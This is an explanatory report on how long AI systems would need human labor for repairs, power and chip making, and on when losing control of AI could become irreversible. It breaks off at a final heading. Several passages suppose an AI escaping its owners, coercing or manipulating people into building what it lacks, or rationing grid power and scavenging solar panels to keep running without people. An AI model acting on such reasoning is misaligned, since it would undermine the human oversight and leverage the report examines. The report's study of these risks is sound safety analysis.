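# When AI would stop needing people, and when losing control of it would become irreversible

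## What human leverage over AI consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips in data centers, which draw power from an electricity grid. People manufacture the chips, replace failed parts, operate the power plants, and do the lifting, wiring and cleaning. As long as AI systems need this work, people could in principle stop doing it, which gives them leverage over AI. Researchers and forecasters disagree about how long the need will last, and about whether people could permanently lose control of AI before it ends.

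If people did stop, some parts of the system would fail much sooner than others. Some data centers use batteries to smooth out swings in their power demand, and Fortune (2026), citing the Uptime Institute (an advisory body for data-center operators) among others, reported that the strain has sometimes forced operators to replace them within months or even weeks. A post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates that graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, last about five to seven years. The post also notes that people run the power plants, and that a grid has countless parts that break and need replacements from factories with their own workers. The effect of stopping therefore depends on which input people withhold, and also on what they themselves lose by withholding it.

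### Power as the other side of dependence

Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by withholding something it needs. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a short theory on this idea. He objected to treating power as something a person or group simply has. To call someone powerful, he thought, is empty until one adds "over whom". He placed power in the relation between two parties and set it equal to dependence:

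P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls as B can get the same thing elsewhere more easily and at lower cost. A home builder who needs a loan has little bargaining power with the only lender in town, and more once a second lender opens.

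A data center depends on its technicians to the degree that it needs repairs and has no other way to get them. A repair robot lowers that dependence even if it is slow and expensive, and a cheap, reliable one lowers it much further.

Emerson treated power as a potential that becomes visible only when one party makes a demand that the other resists. Human leverage over AI could therefore shrink for years without anyone noticing, since people rarely make such demands in ordinary times. Dependence also runs in both directions, and when two parties depend on each other equally, each still has power over the other. Hospitals, companies and governments that come to rely on AI give whoever runs it power over them. Weaker parties can gain power by acting as one, and Emerson gave the rise of organized labor as an example. Technicians who all walk out together have more leverage than one who walks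 out alone, because the employer has nobody left to hire.

Emerson wrote about people and groups, whose dependence comes from what they want, so his theory needs some care when one party is a machine. In a dispute today, the other party would normally be the company that owns the AI, so the theory applies as it stands. If an AI system had escaped its owner's control and had long-term goals, the prospect of a shutdown might change its behavior. AI Impacts assumes such goals when it argues that an AI that killed everyone now would probably doom itself too. A system without long-term goals would have nothing to bargain for, so people could still stop it by cutting off its power but could not expect to influence it by threatening to.

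An AI that needed people would resemble an empire, which depended on the labor, taxes and soldiers of its subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI step by step, argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them for work, revenue and military service. Colonial subjects could refuse to supply these things. In January 1950 Kwame Nkrumah, who led the Convention People's Party in the Gold Coast (the British colony that became Ghana), called a general strike and a boycott of British goods under the name Positive Action. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, an archive at Swarthmore College, the campaign brought transport to a standstill and lasted 21 days, through a state of emergency and the arrest of its leaders. Nkrumah's party swept the election of February 1951, and independence came in 1957. How much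 the strike contributed is less certain. The Edward A. Ulzen Memorial Foundation's *January 7, 1950* says some strikers went back to work once the colony's radio station announced that the civil service was recruiting, and *Ghana (Gold Coast) to 1957*, from the bibliography civilresistance.info, notes that some historians dispute the campaign's significance. The comparison also overstates human leverage over AI in one respect. Colonial officials could replace strikers only with other people, who could also strike, while an AI system that replaced its workers with robots would not face that risk.

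### The AI production stack

The AI production stack is the chain of mines, factories, power plants, data centers and workers that makes and runs AI systems. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, asks what AI systems would have to do for themselves if every person were gone. In Cotra's sketch, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), put up buildings to hold the chips, and build new power sources to run them. They would also have to keep repairing all of it to avoid powering down.

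People supply four inputs along this chain that need separate discussion: data-center upkeep, electricity, chips and manual work. These overlap because the first three also depend on manual work, since automation tends to leave gaps that somebody has to fill on the spot. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a published debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee described tasks of which a robot might do 99 percent while a person does the rest. He said that if the chain needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

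Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, though she does not claim to know the number. She has called for a detailed map of the stack so that researchers could track the number as it shrinks. The map would be hard to draw because, as debate moderator Clara Collier remarked, the chips and energy behind AI are difficult to separate from the rest of the economy. This also makes it hard for workers to target AI alone. A copper miner who stops work withholds copper from everyone, and a power-plant crew that walks out cuts power to homes as well as data centers. Technicians inside a data center can disrupt AI with less effect on everyone else.

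### Three lengths of time

Whether people could use any of these inputs as leverage depends on three durations.

Endurance is how long AI systems keep working after people stop supplying an input such as chips. It comes from stocks, spare capacity and slow wear. It also depends on whether the aim is to stop AI systems from running or from expanding. If chips last as long as AI Impacts estimates, a halt in deliveries would leave many existing data centers running for years, but their expansion would end once operators had installed the last chips in the pipeline. Cotra notes that AI systems might also get more out of existing hardware by rewriting their own code to fit more copies onto the same machines.

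Replacement time is how long AI-run systems would need to supply the input themselves after people withhold it. Preparing in advance shortens it. An AI Impacts post argues that no AI could be confident of running its own supply chain without first trying out every part of it, and that people would notice such trials far more easily than deception. A reader commented that the post doesn't try to think from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways around the difficulties. The objection is partly fair, since the post lists obstacles without estimating how long a capable system would need to overcome them.

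Holding-out time is how long people can keep withholding the input before the stoppage does them too much harm to continue. The leaders of the Gold Coast strike agreed to keep water, electricity and medical care running, which made the strike easier for the public to bear. People who have handed such services to AI may not have that option. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a future in which livelihoods depend on automated processes that nobody can easily unwind, people have lost the skills to take over again, and a government that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger the country. People might then control an essential input and still be unable to withhold it for long.

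The following test is the report's own, a simplification and not a result from the literature. Withholding an input works only if its endurance is shorter than both its replacement time and the holding-out time. With E for endurance, R for replacement time and H for holding-out time:

E < R and E < H

A fuel strike illustrates this. Suppose tanker drivers stop deliveries to a city whose tanks hold ten days of fuel. If the drivers can go without wages for only a week, they will return to work before anyone runs short. If they have savings for a month but the city can replace them with soldiers by day six, they still lose. Now suppose the tanks hold three days of fuel, the army needs a week to find drivers, and the strikers can last two weeks. The city runs out on day three and has to negotiate or go without fuel for several days.

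Even then the strike might fail, because the city could arrest the drivers or put up with the shortage. The test gives only a necessary condition, and it assumes that the people who supply an input can agree to stop together.

All three durations can change. Stockpiles lengthen endurance, better robots shorten replacement time, and reliance on AI shortens holding-out time, so human leverage tends to shrink. Rushed construction can temporarily counter this trend by making data centers more fragile, which reduces their endurance. According to Fortune, several people familiar with new AI data centers think that companies in a hurry to build have installed too little of the equipment that steadies the power supply.

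### Self-sufficiency, adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI is the end point of this drift. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition depends on what AI systems actually do as well as what they could do. If an AI could run a power plant but people still ran it, the AI might not manage to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition because she expects companies to automate the stack quickly once they can.

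In terms of the three durations, self-sufficiency requires that AI-run systems could replace every human-supplied input before it ran out. A single input they couldn't replace in time would eventually bring them down. The definition leaves out holding-out time because nobody is left to hold out in Cotra's scenario. But holding-out time matters a great deal in real disputes, and it is why people could lose their leverage well before AI became self-sufficient. Even if machines could never replace an input, threatening to withhold it is useless if doing so would ruin people first.

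In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path to full automation into stages by comparing how much a sector's output would fall without its people and how much it would fall without its machines. In farming, her example, output would fall by 100 percent if every worker left today, because tractors and combine harvesters do not plant and harvest by themselves. If the machines were removed and people had to farm like medieval peasants, she estimates that yields would fall by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive.

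Adequacy is the first point at which machines would still produce something, however little, if the people were removed. Parity comes when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many subtasks at that stage, and removing them could still do serious damage. Supremacy is the point at which removing the people raises output. Chess has reached it, since a person who joins a strong chess program can at best defer to its every move.

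People can keep much of their leverage after AI reaches adequacy, because a walkout could still cut output by 95 percent. Adequacy in AI production also falls short of self-sufficiency. Machines that made only a few replacement parts a month would meet the definition of adequacy, but they would eventually shut down if the old parts failed faster. A strike loses all its force at supremacy, when the machines would produce more without the strikers.

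Observers may also not notice when AI reaches adequacy. Cotra thinks AI agents left to do AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but she concedes she cannot be sure, because nobody would bother to hand research over to machines that might barely manage it. She also expects an ambiguous period around self-sufficiency, when a few people still do scattered tasks and no one can tell how replaceable they are.

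### Three dates that are easy to confuse

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that it no longer needs people, within ten years. This could happen without AI taking power, because people could own a fully automated stack whose machines still followed their orders. But they would then be relying on the machines' obedience and could no longer back up an order by withholding their work.

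Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems might control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and they could manipulate or coerce some of those people into building whatever they lacked. Her argument that AIs would have to become self-sufficient first applies only to human extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before then would also destroy themselves.

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer significantly change the outcome. It could come before both other dates, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020). It depends on whether people could still regain control if they tried.

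Official definitions of "loss of control" disagree about whether the loss is irreversible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organization Apollo Research, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, implied that there would be no clear path back. The report's 2026 edition, as summarized by the security association ASIS International, allows that regaining control could be possible but expensive. The playbook therefore separates "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, from a "strict" form that is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

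People could survive, perhaps comfortably, without any say in civilization's course. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this permanent human disempowerment, and count it as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. In their account, those means include withholding labor, effective decision rights, replacements for the AI systems in use, and institutions that can still revise the arrangement.

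## Keeping data centers running: repairs and electricity

Existing AI systems depend every day on people to maintain their hardware and supply electricity. Unlike a halt in chip deliveries, a failed cooling pump or an empty fuel bunker could stop them within hours.

### What breaks and who fixes it

A typical AI server holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs) along with ordinary processors, memory, storage drives and network cards. Cables connect thousands of these servers into one cluster, and something in such a cluster fails every few hours. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. Those 220 faults amount to an annual fault rate of about 9 percent per GPU. Shilov's *Datacenter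 GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the same rate, based on Meta's results.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent record from Meta. A recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused the most, 23 percent of all interruptions, followed by devices on the PCIe connections inside the server, at 18 percent. Faulty GPU computation was once the top cause but had fallen to 7 percent. Network switches and cables caused 5 percent and cooling 0.3 percent. With eight GPUs to a server, the hardware fault rate is about 8 percent per GPU per year, close to the 2024 figure.

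Other clusters have a different mix of failures. Lablup reproduces a fault table from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which memory errors make up 39 percent of failures and faulty optical cables 0.9 percent. Lablup's own log covers 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days, an annual failure rate of 22 percent per GPU. But 17 failures are too few to show that newer chips are worse, and five of them were loosely defined problems such as slow performance. The evidence that newer chips have more memory errors is firmer. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting failed training jobs, cites a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more than twice as much memory.

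Many interruptions happen without any part breaking. According to *Leto*, restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 percent. Resets and reboots fix many of the remaining failures. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, a model that Nvidia released in 2018, ran it for a year and logged 58 incidents. Resets fixed 50 of them, and the other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU.

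An AI system with access to a data center's management network could do the resets and reboots itself, and much of the diagnosis is computer work too. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 faults into training jobs to test a diagnostic program, which identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Corrupted calculations were harder to diagnose. Staff traced 37 interruptions caused by them to seven servers, and some of the investigations lasted several days. Software may also learn to predict faults. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) compared ByteDance's repair tickets with sensor readings taken before GPUs overheated, lost power or developed memory faults, and found that each kind of fault needs its own warning model.

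People do the physical work of pulling out servers, swapping processors and GPUs, cleaning and reseating optical connectors, and sending units back to the manufacturer. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Neglect does harm even when every part still works. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days. During the testing period, one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset.

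### How fast an unattended fleet would shrink

Suppose that a constant fraction r of the surviving machines fails each year and nobody replaces them. A fleet of N₀ machines then shrinks over t years to

N(t) = N₀ e^(−rt)

and reaches half its size after ln 2 / r years. For Shilov's 9 percent that is 0.693 / 0.09, or about 7.7 years.

The 9 percent figure has two errors with opposite effects. It is based on every interruption being a dead GPU, which makes the fleet shrink too fast. But counting GPUs one at a time makes the fleet shrink too slowly, because a healthy GPU is useless once the server around it dies. In the second-hand cluster, only one of the 128 GPUs broke, but so did five processors across the 16 servers. A technician can replace a processor quickly, but without a technician, each dead processor might have taken eight working GPUs out of service.

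Counting servers avoids the second error. Meta's 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day come to 0.84 per server per year. If the share that needs a new part is the same as in the second-hand cluster, 8 in 58, then r is about 0.12 and half the servers would be gone after six years. If instead every failure that a simple restart did not fix at ByteDance, 77 percent of the total, permanently disabled the server, half would be gone in 13 months. This is surely too pessimistic, since resets and reboots would save many of them.

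| Assumption | r per year | Half the fleet gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that Cao and colleagues replaced, per GPU | 0.06 | 11 years |
| Llama 3 GPU faults, all permanent, per GPU | 0.09 | 7.7 years |
| Meta's recent rate, 14 percent permanent, per server | 0.12 | 6 years |
| Five dead processors in 16 servers, per server | 0.31 | 2.2 years |
| Meta's recent rate, 77 percent permanent, per server | 0.65 | 1.1 years |

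Six years is the most reasonable of these, and it falls within AI Impacts' estimate that a GPU lasts five to seven years. But the six-year figure combines one company's failure rate with the repair record of a small cluster of old hardware, so it could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The formula also assumes that r stays constant, while real hardware ages. Records from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for nearly seven years, don't settle how much this matters, because estimates of its GPU failure rate differ widely. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting failure times, counts 4,220 failures of two kinds among 19,319 of Titan's GPUs, which implies a rate of at least 3 percent a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives Titan's GPUs an average life of 2.8 years, or a rate of about 30 percent a year. Part of the gap may arise because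 the *GATE* average leaves out GPUs that never failed, which were most of those in the *SSH-Net* data.

Claims about how long today's chips last also conflict. Shilov reported that an unnamed Google architect estimated one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that estimate to a social media post in which one anonymous person quoted another. Goedecke pointed instead to Google's claim that some of its own AI chips were still working after eight years, and to a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server.

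All of these rates come from buildings where people maintain the shared equipment, which is partly why cooling caused only 0.3 percent of Meta's interruptions. A cooling failure can overheat a whole hall, and servers then shut themselves down within minutes to avoid damage. Operators install spare pumps and chillers, so a hall would survive the first breakdown and perhaps several more, but filters would keep clogging and seals would keep leaking. In an ordinary building that nobody entered, the cooling would probably fail within months, long before half the servers did.

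The effect of a fault also depends on what the machines are doing. A large training run ties its GPUs together so closely that one failure can stop all of them. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes and a restart that takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for useful work. They raised this to 80 percent by splitting the run into groups that can drop out and rejoin while the others continue. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* reaches a similar conclusion about a different method, in which machines recover their state from each other's memory instead of from slow storage. Neither method repairs the failed machines, so without technicians a run would use up its spares and then have to continue on fewer machines.

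Copies of a finished model run separately, so the failure of one does not stop the others. A site with 100,000 GPUs and one copy per server would run 12,500 copies, and at r = 0.12 it would lose about 1,400 of them in the first year. Within a server, losing one GPU can slow the model disproportionately. *FailSafe* (2025), a paper on keeping models available during faults, found that spreading one 70-billion-parameter model over seven GPUs instead of eight could make part of the computation take up to twice as long. Still, a walkout by technicians would slow the training of new models well before it noticeably reduced the use of existing ones.

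### Machines that nobody can reach

Microsoft has tested running servers where no technician could repair them, so any that failed stayed off. In spring 2018, its Project Natick team lowered a steel vessel with 864 servers to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 117 feet down. The team had filled the vessel with dry nitrogen, and it drew power from a local grid that ran on wind, solar and experimental sources. When the team raised it in July 2020, the servers' failure rate was one-eighth that of a control group on land, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick*. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* counted eight failures among 855 servers, or about 0.5 percent a year, which implies nearly 4 percent a year for the servers on land.

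The team suspected that nitrogen helped because it corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and that the absence of people helped because technicians bump components. If the team was right, technicians cause some of the faults they fix, and a sealed data center would need fewer repairs, which would partly make up for having nobody to do them. But the experiment changed several conditions at once. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* pointed out that nobody had shown that the two groups used similar hardware under a similar load. Natick's racks also gave off far less heat than the latest AI racks, which can draw more than 100 kilowatts each.

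Microsoft has since dropped the project. It had planned to replace every server in a sealed data center about once every five years, so people would have had to return with new machines. Natick is therefore evidence only that ordinary servers can run for two years with almost no losses in a vessel Microsoft built for them.

Orbit would be harder to reach than the seafloor. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite carrying one H100 GPU in November 2025. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. One GPU is too small a sample to measure a failure rate. Satellites would have sunlight for power but no repair crew, so they would last only as long as their hardware. Operators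 could replace them only by launching new ones, which depends on factories and launch sites that people run.

### Repair robots

Robots could take over some of the work of data center technicians. Automated tape libraries have fetched and loaded storage cartridges for decades, which works because the cartridges, shelves and drives have standard shapes. Alibaba has described a robot that replaces failed hard drives. South Korea's Naver uses robots to carry and shelve servers at its Gak Sejong data center, and Microsoft researchers have built prototypes that clean optical transceivers, the plugs that turn electrical signals into light. Each of these machines does one job in a place that people have arranged to suit it.

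A former Google employee who worked on data-center reliability wrote in an online discussion that it is really hard to get a robot to reseat optical cables reliably. Reseating means unplugging a connector and pushing it back in to restore good contact, which takes a person a few seconds. A robot has to find the right plug in a dense bundle and release its latch without bending neighboring fibers or letting dust onto the contact. The former employee thought a very capable AI could solve the problem, but asked why it would bother when a person does the job on about 90 watts. Another participant replied that people are cheap now but will not always be the cheapest option.

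The cost argument explains why companies still employ technicians, but it would not hold after a walkout, when the owner would be choosing between a slow, expensive robot and no repairs at all. Cable faults are also a small part of the problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites production figures from Alibaba showing that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, and 0.051 percent of the switches suffer critical errors or crashes. Both rates stay below 1 percent over a year, so an operator could leave dead links alone for a long time. Alibaba also connects each server to two switches, so losing one does not cut the server off. A leaking coolant pipe or a burnt-out power unit would be harder for robots to repair, because the work is different each time and a delay could mean losing a whole hall.

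### What power plants need from their staff

A data center can go without outside electricity for much less time than it can go without repairs. Its batteries typically cover the minutes until diesel generators start, and the diesel on site often lasts one to three days. After that, the data center needs the grid or a power plant of its own. Power plants differ greatly in how long they would run without staff. The durations in the table are rough estimates based on how each type works, because nobody tests this by running large plants unstaffed.

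| Plant | What the staff do | Fuel at hand | Likely time without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Watch the turbines, restart them after faults, inspect the hot parts | Almost none on site, since pipelines deliver continuously | Days to weeks |
| Coal | Move coal, clear ash, fix boiler leaks | Weeks to months in the yard, about a day in the bunkers | About a day |
| Nuclear | Supervise at all times, restart after automatic shutdowns, refuel | 18 to 24 months in the reactor | Weeks to months, if the grid stays up |
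| Hydro | Clear debris from intakes, service gates and bearings | The reservoir | Months, perhaps longer |
| Solar with batteries | Clean panels, replace failed electronics | None needed | Years, with falling output |

Without workers, a coal plant may stop within a day even with two months of fuel in its yard, because people drive the bulldozers that push coal onto the conveyors feeding its bunkers. A gas plant needs little work of this kind, but its fuel comes through wells, processing plants and compressor stations that other people look after. Control centers already operate many compressor stations remotely, so gas might keep flowing for a while without local crews, until minor faults shut stations down and nobody came to fix them.

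Nuclear plants can run longer without new fuel than any other fuel-burning plant, but they also have the most protective controls. A reactor shuts itself down when instruments detect a fault or when the grid connection fails, and US rules require licensed operators to be present whenever it runs. The fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so pumps must keep cooling it. If the grid is down, the pumps depend on backup diesel generators, which typically have about a week's supply of diesel. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the backup power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Nuclear workers who wanted to cut off AI would therefore have to stay long enough to shut the plant down safely.

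Hydroelectric stations need the least attention of the large plants, and many already run by remote control. Solar farms run without staff most of the time. Panels lose roughly half a percent of their output a year, so after 30 years they would still produce about 86 percent of their original output. The inverters that convert their current and the batteries that store their energy often wear out after 10 to 15 years.

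A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. To run on solar power alone, it would need 400 megawatts of panels, assuming they average a quarter of their rated output. It would also need batteries that hold 1,600 megawatt-hours to get through 16 hours without useful sun. Cloudy weeks and winter would raise both numbers.

### Would the grid collapse within days?

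A grid has to match supply and demand every second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches. When a large one threatens to damage equipment, protective relays disconnect the lines, plants or customers involved, and people have to find out what happened and reconnect them. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault kept alarms from reaching the control room, and the blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. On April 28, 2025, a cascade of disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds, and operators took until the next morning to restore most of the supply. Without crews, either blackout would have lasted indefinitely. Storms would also bring down more lines each season, and those lines would stay down. A large transformer can take years to replace.

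In an online argument about whether an AI could survive the sudden death of everyone, one participant claimed that the grid would collapse within days and that the generators would break within weeks or months, leaving the AI no time to build replacements. The participant cited only two Reddit threads as evidence, one of them from a forum on surviving zombies. The behavior of real grids does support the first part of the claim. Coal plants would stop almost at once, other plants would shut down automatically with nobody to restart them, and the sudden drop in human demand would unbalance the grid.

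Others have argued that an AI could shut off every load except its data centers to make the remaining fuel last longer. If data centers use a twentieth of a region's electricity, a stock of gas that normally lasts 40 days would last 800. But this helps only where fuel reaches the generator without human labor, and coal plants need people to drive the bulldozers that move the coal. Large plants also run poorly, or not at all, far below their normal output, so the AI would have to keep a few of them running and shut the rest down in an orderly way. It would also have to power the gas compressors, water pumps and communication lines that the plants and data centers depend on. A well-prepared AI that controlled the grid's switches might manage this with hydroelectric and gas plants for weeks or months, but one that lost its operators without warning probably could not.

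The stronger reply relies on solar panels. One participant imagined an AI about as capable as a brilliant human scientist, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It would use the robots to scavenge more chips and panels from abandoned houses. Panels can last about 30 years, so this AI would not need the grid. The person who had predicted the collapse conceded that it could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly". Another participant doubted that the robots could make good copies of themselves from salvaged parts before they wore out.

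The concession depends on an AI that needs very little computing. An H100 server with eight GPUs draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so running one day and night would take around 40 kilowatts of panels, or six fair-sized rooftops' worth, plus batteries. Robots would have to collect and rewire this equipment, and many home systems shut off when the grid fails. A handful of servers could keep running this way, but a data center could not unless its owner had built the panels and batteries beforehand.

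### Power plants on the data center's own land

AI companies have begun to build their own power supplies, mainly because grid connections take years. In 2025 xAI ran gas turbines beside its Colossus data center in Memphis, and that July the county health department granted permits for 15 of them. The company put more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second site. The Abilene, Texas, campus that Crusoe built for OpenAI and Oracle has its own gas plant. Other developers have chosen fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. In January 2026 the utility American Electric Power agreed to buy about $2.65 billion of fuel cells from Bloom Energy for a site in Wyoming.

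On-site gas plants protect a data center from grid failures and prevent the utility from shutting it down by cutting off its electricity. They would not keep it running much longer if gas crews stopped work, because gas is bulky and a site can store very little of it. Turbines that run all year need regular inspections by skilled mechanics, and fuel cells need new internal parts after several years. A site with its own turbines therefore still needs people, though fewer of them, and most work for the AI company or its contractors instead of a public utility. Batteries and solar panels would reduce the need for people far more than turbines do, since they need no fuel deliveries.

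On-site power plants also add to the workers who could stop AI without hurting everyone else, because the mechanics who maintain a data center's turbines, unlike a utility's crew, could stop work with little effect beyond the data center. People who control a switch don't have to wait for fuel to run out. A utility can cut off a site in seconds, after which the site can run only as long as its diesel lasts.

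### Endurance and replacement time

An ordinary data center that nobody entered would probably run for some months before its cooling or power equipment failed. If that shared equipment held out, about half the servers would still work after six years, and the Natick results suggest that a sealed design could do better. It is harder to estimate how long AI would need to replace technicians. If they withdrew today, AI-run systems would probably need three to ten years to take over their work, because repair robots still handle single tasks and general repairs require something closer to a human hand. Owners could shorten that time considerably by designing new data centers for robots, with standard modules that a machine can pull out and replace.

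A data center that relies on the grid could run for about one to three days after its supply fails, and the grid itself might last from a few days to a few weeks without any staff. A data center with its own solar panels and batteries could run for years. Replacing the people who keep the grid running would again take several years today, perhaps five or more, because software can do much of the control-room work but cannot drive the bulldozers, mend power lines or service turbines. Grid power would therefore fail long before those workers could be replaced. The comparison is far less clear for repairs. If technicians stopped work, it would take months to have much effect, and possibly years if the owner had planned for their absence.

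## Making new chips

Servers that technicians cannot repair must be replaced, and AI can expand only if chip factories, called fabs, keep making more chips. Fabs are harder to replace than anything inside a data center. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that make chips at that level. TSMC buys its machines and materials from a few companies, some of which have no competitor.

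### From quartz to a finished AI chip

Chips start as silicon, which producers extract from quartz in electric furnaces and purify until fewer than about one atom in a billion is an impurity. Wafer makers melt the silicon in a crucible, dip in a small seed crystal, and slowly pull it upward while turning it. The silicon freezes onto the seed as a single cylindrical crystal 300 millimeters across, which they saw into wafers less than a millimeter thick.

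The crucible is also made of quartz, which has to be exceptionally pure because impurities would leak into the melt. Most of this quartz comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut down both in September 2024. They resumed work within weeks, and chipmakers reported no serious shortage because crucible makers held stocks.

In the fab, machines build the circuit layer by layer. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography scanner then projects the circuit's pattern onto the coating through a patterned plate called a mask. A chemical bath washes away part of the coating, and an etching tool uses electrically charged gas to cut into the film where the coating is gone. Other machines clean, polish and inspect the wafer. Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 such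 steps and usually three months or more in total.

The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners. These fire a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, and mirrors collect the light the tin gives off. The Dutch company ASML has a global monopoly on these scanners, according to Pan, Cao and Qu in *Tech war*.

The finished wafer then goes to packaging, where machines cut it into separate chips and mount each AI chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which causes many of the failures in Meta's clusters. Mint reported in December 2026 that TSMC still did all its advanced packaging in Asia, so it had to send even chips from its Arizona fab to Taiwan.

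| Step | What machines do alone | What people do | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz for crucibles | Crush, sort and wash the rock | Blast and dig, drive loaders, repair the plant | Two companies in one North Carolina town |
| Silicon wafers | Control crystal growth, slice and polish | Load crucibles, clean and rebuild furnaces | Five companies make most wafers |
| Lithography | Align and expose more than 100 wafers an hour | Install scanners, replace parts, trace errors | ASML alone for EUV; Nikon and Canon also make older types |
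| Deposition and etching | Run each recipe and make small corrections | Clean chambers, replace worn parts, develop recipes | Mostly Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection | Scan wafers and sort the defects | Work out what caused them | KLA for much of it |
| Memory and packaging | Stack, bond and test chips | Set up lines, repair machines, deal with odd failures | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory; TSMC for much of the packaging |

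If ASML's staff stopped work, TSMC could not buy EUV scanners from anyone else. No other group of workers of that size involved in producing AI could limit future chip supply as much.

### Who works in a fab

Process engineers choose the temperature, gas mixture, power and time for each step. They also try to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A TSMC job advertisement for its Arizona yield department lists reducing defects, improving yield and refining inspection methods. If chips near the edge of the wafer begin to fail, the cause could be a worn part in an etching tool, a partly blocked gas nozzle, or a film that went on unevenly fifty steps earlier. Software can narrow the search, but an engineer usually has to think of an experiment to tell the possible causes apart.

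Equipment technicians keep the machines working. Etching wears away the ring that surrounds the wafer and leaves residue on the chamber walls, so technicians regularly open the chamber, change the ring, clean the walls, close the chamber and run test wafers until the results look right. Two machines of the same model may behave slightly differently afterward.

Field-service engineers, the third group, work for the toolmakers and spend much of their time in customers' fabs. They install and calibrate new machines and do repairs that the fabs' own technicians can't.

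Building a fab takes far more people than running one. TSMC expects the first three phases of its Arizona campus to create 6,000 direct jobs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), or about 2,000 per phase. It also expects tens of thousands of jobs in construction and at suppliers. Nikkei's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona* describes projects with tens of thousands of technicians, who must place every gas, chemical and water pipe carefully because the layout affects the quality of the chips. AI systems would therefore need to replace far fewer workers to keep existing fabs running than to build new ones.

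### How automated fabs are

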